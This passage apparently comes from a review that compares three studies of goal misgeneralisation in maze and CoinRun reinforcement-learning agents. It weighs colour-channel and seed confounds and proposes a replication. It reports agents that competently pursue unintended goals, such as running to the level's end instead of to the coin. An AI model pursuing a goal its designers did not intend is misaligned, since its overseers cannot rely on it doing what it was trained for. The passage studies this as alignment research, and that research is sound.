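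Giving each colour its own channel removes overlap between objects only if the floor is dark. A pure red object has a value of 255 in the red channel and 0 in the others. On a white floor, which is bright in all three channels, the red object disappears from the red channel and shows up as a dark patch in the green and blue ones. A blue object would be dark in the red and green channels, so both objects would show up in the green channel.

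Each agent had only one seed. Brown and Young argue that testing many combinations of goals serves a similar purpose to repeating runs. This is reasonable for an average over colours and shapes, though 12 agents are few, and the 96 agents with a second goal were not independent because they started as copies of those 12. The argument doesn't apply to results for individual goals. The red-diamond agent may have favoured red because diamonds are hard to recognise or because of its seed, and one run is not enough to tell which.

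### How far the studies contradict each other

The three studies differ in too many ways for the most recent one to refute the original directly.

| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze size in squares | 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 | 5 × 5 | 8 × 8 |
| Agent's view in pixels | 64 × 64 | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 |
| Training goals | Yellow line | Yellow, red or white line | 12 combinations of colour and shape |
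| Surroundings | Textured | Textured, black or grey | Black walls |
| Training steps | 200 million | 10 million for the first 100 agents | 3 million per goal |
| Seeds per condition | Several | 100 or 512 | 1 |

Brown and Young also used a different network. Any of these differences could have made shape easier to learn, and the larger drawings are an obvious candidate. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expect agents in more complex visual environments to prefer either colour or shape, and suggest that their simplified maze may have been too uniform for agents to learn anything general.

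The finding that agents can competently pursue an unintended object is still well supported. Most agents in the cleaned maze went quickly to the gem, and the finding holds whether they found it by its yellowness or by its brightness in one channel. CoinRun provides evidence that doesn't depend on colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. To test whether it was heading for the wall there, they made the wall passable, and the agent continued through it in all 114 cases.

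The researchers ran no comparable test to find out what the maze agent was responding to. They warned that other objectives might explain the behaviour in their experiments, and said a plausible unintended goal was enough for their purposes. That is fair for demonstrating goal misgeneralisation, but it does not support the broader claim that networks prefer colour to shape.

Agents that chose the yellow gem over a green line did use colour, even if they responded to only one colour channel, since they passed over an object of the right shape. But other agents from the same training procedure chose the green line, and nearly all the agents trained on a white line failed to show a strong, competent preference for the matching colour. We would not expect either result if the agents had a general preference for colour.

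Repeating Brown and Young's 12 single-goal conditions with 20 seeds each would take 240 training runs, fewer than the 298 agents in their full study. The experimenter could remove the main doubts about the comparison by replacing black with a colour that differs from the walls and checking how each object appears against the floor in every channel. The experimenter could then test the same agents with the view shrunk in steps, to find out whether the size of the drawings explains the disagreement with the original study. Before that test, the experimenter would train separate agents at each size to confirm that they can still learn shape alone.
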